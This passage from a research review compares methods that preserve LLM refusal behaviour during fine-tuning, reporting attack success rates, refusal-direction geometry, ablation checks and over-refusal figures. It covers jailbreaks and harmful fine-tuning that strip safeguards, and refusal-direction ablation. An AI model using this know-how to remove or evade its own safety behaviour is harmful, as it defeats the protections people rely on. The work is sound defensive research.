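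In contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that certain jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal without fully reversing the harmfulness signal. They list the study by Jain and colleagues among those that treat the two signals as one, which may explain part of the disagreement. If the harmfulness signal remains during a jailbreak, replay might stop the attack by strengthening the link between that signal and refusal. But if the jailbreak makes the request look harmless inside the model, replaying direct requests probably helps much less.

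### Training methods that protect internal geometry

If preserving the refusal direction tells so little about safety, it is surprising that methods designed to preserve it work well. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, describe one that uses no replay. It leaves the model's weights alone and learns small edits to the activations that help with the new task. Before training, it finds several refusal directions in the starting model. It then minimizes

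L = L_task + λ · ‖Pδ‖²

Here δ is an edit to an activation, and P keeps only the part of the edit that lies in the space spanned by the refusal directions. The penalty, weighted by λ, discourages changes in that space and leaves the rest of the activation free for learning the task.

After training on harmless math problems with ordinary LoRA, Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate (ASR) of 34% to 39% on three test sets. With RefusalGuard, the ASR was 3.5% to 5.0%, and accuracy on the math problems was 79.3%, compared with 81.0% for LoRA. Training on medical questions gave similar results.

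Asif and Amiri also varied λ on the same model. In the table below, alignment is the cosine between a harmful prompt's activation and the part of that activation that lies in the original refusal space. The starting model had an alignment of 0.91 and an ASR of 7%.

| λ | Alignment | ASR | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 41% | 0.781 |
| 0.01 | 0.72 | 27% | 0.779 |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 17% | 0.776 |
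| 0.10 | 0.84 | 12% | 0.772 |
| 0.20 | 0.87 | 9% | 0.764 |
| 0.50 | 0.89 | 7% | 0.749 |

Only the strength of the penalty changed, and alignment and safety improved together at every step, which is better evidence than a comparison of unrelated models. It is less certain that the protected space is specific to refusal. An alignment of 0.91 means that about 83% of the activation's squared length lies in that space, which apparently had only four dimensions out of thousands. The space may therefore contain general features of the activations, in which case the penalty could work partly by limiting change of any kind. A good control would be to protect four other directions that make up a similar share of the activation. Asif and Amiri also didn't test for over-refusal.

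Tian and colleagues' SafeHold replays the same eight harmful prompts from AdvBench in every training update, all paired with one stock refusal. One part of the safety loss is ordinary supervised replay of that refusal. The other part keeps the model's probabilities for the first token of the response close to the starting model's, much as distillation replay does for the whole response.

SafeHold was tested by fine-tuning five models on 300 harmful requests with harmful answers. The average attack success rate on three sets of requests for malicious code was 95.1% without protection and 23.1% with SafeHold. Matching only the first-token probabilities lowered the rate to 71.9%, so keeping the start of the response close to the original was not enough.

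Tian and colleagues also computed a "harmfulness direction" for each model from 48 harmful and 48 harmless cybersecurity requests, and measured its angle from the starting model's direction. The angle averaged 54.4 degrees without protection and 20.4 degrees with SafeHold, although controlling the angle was not a training objective. The team takes the smaller angle as additional evidence that SafeHold preserves safety.

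Including the starting models weakens that argument. Their angle is zero by definition, but their average ASR was 52.0%, more than twice the average with SafeHold, so the safest models were not the ones closest to the original direction. SafeHold must have taught these models new refusals as well as preserved old ones.

Tian and colleagues also tracked individual neurons associated with harmful prompts. Harmful fine-tuning made 44% to 55% of them less active, and SafeHold made 63% to 77% of those neurons more active again. Neither result is very informative, because about half the neurons would become less active if training changed them at random, and neurons picked for unusually low activity in one model will tend to be more active in another.

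SafeHold's over-refusal results also need checking. Its models refused only 2.7% of harmless XSTest prompts on average, but the unprotected models refused 59% of them while complying with nearly every harmful request, a strange combination that casts some doubt on the measurements.

### Why the correlation breaks down between methods

RefusalGuard's training does not teach new refusals. λ mainly controls how much of the old refusal process remains, so the model's distance from its original geometry is a good measure of how much safety it has lost. Supervised replay adds another source of refusals, so a model can move far from its original geometry and still refuse more harmful requests than before.

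For Mistral, the relationship between how far a model moved and its ASR can reverse depending on which models are compared. Among the starting model, plain fine-tuning and distillation replay, the model that moved furthest had the highest ASR. The supervised replay model moved further than all three and had the lowest ASR.

A model that stays close to its starting model also keeps that model's faults, so a high cosine similarity is better evidence of preservation than of safety. It is only weak evidence of preservation when the training also added new refusals.

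The numbers also aren't comparable between studies. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured at the last token of the formatted prompt for Mistral and at the fifth from the end for Llama. Asif and Amiri measured a space with several dimensions, and Tian and colleagues measured a harmfulness direction. A nearby token can represent harmfulness more than refusal, so two measurements with the same name may be of different things.

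### Internal checks worth running

Ablation is the most useful internal check for a developer who has access to the model's weights. Ideally, the developer removes two refusal directions from the replayed model in separate runs, one computed from that model and one from the starting model. If removing the starting model's direction eliminates about the same share of refusals as it did before fine-tuning, the replayed model probably still refuses through the old process. If refusals continue after both ablations, the developer should try other layers and several directions at once before concluding that replay created a new process. Removing a random direction controls for damage that any ablation might cause. With a few hundred test prompts, the developer could also get separate results for different kinds of harm.

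The developer can also compare harmfulness and refusal signals on harmless prompts that the model began to refuse only after replay. If the refusal signal is strong but the harmfulness signal is no stronger than in the starting model, the model has probably learned to refuse in response to something other than harm. A rise in both signals would suggest that replay changed how the model represents the requests. The developer needs the starting model as a baseline because Zhao and colleagues found a mismatch between the two signals in models that had not gone through replay.

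The probability that a response begins with a refusal is easy to measure and shows small changes that a count of refusals would miss, but it can be badly misleading. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on harmful cybersecurity examples and examined its responses to 110 HarmBench requests. In 32 cases the initial probability of refusal was at least 90%, yet 22 of those responses went on to give harmful content. The cosine is also easy to compute, but it is mainly useful for finding the point in training where something changed.

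These checks cannot replace a behavioral test, because no internal value separates safe models from unsafe ones. Mistral's attack success rate was 7.1% at a cosine similarity of 0.960 and 46.7% at 0.976. Internal measurements also depend on the prompts used to make them, so a direction computed from short English requests may reveal little about how a model handles a question in Bengali or a harmful instruction inside a long email.

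Internal results can still help a developer decide which behavioral tests to run next. If ablation suggests that the model now refuses through a new mechanism, the developer should focus on reworded requests, unfamiliar formats and borderline harmless prompts, where the new mechanism is most likely to behave differently from the original. If the original mechanism seems intact, it is more urgent to test harmful requests that the starting model answered, because the model probably still answers them after replay.
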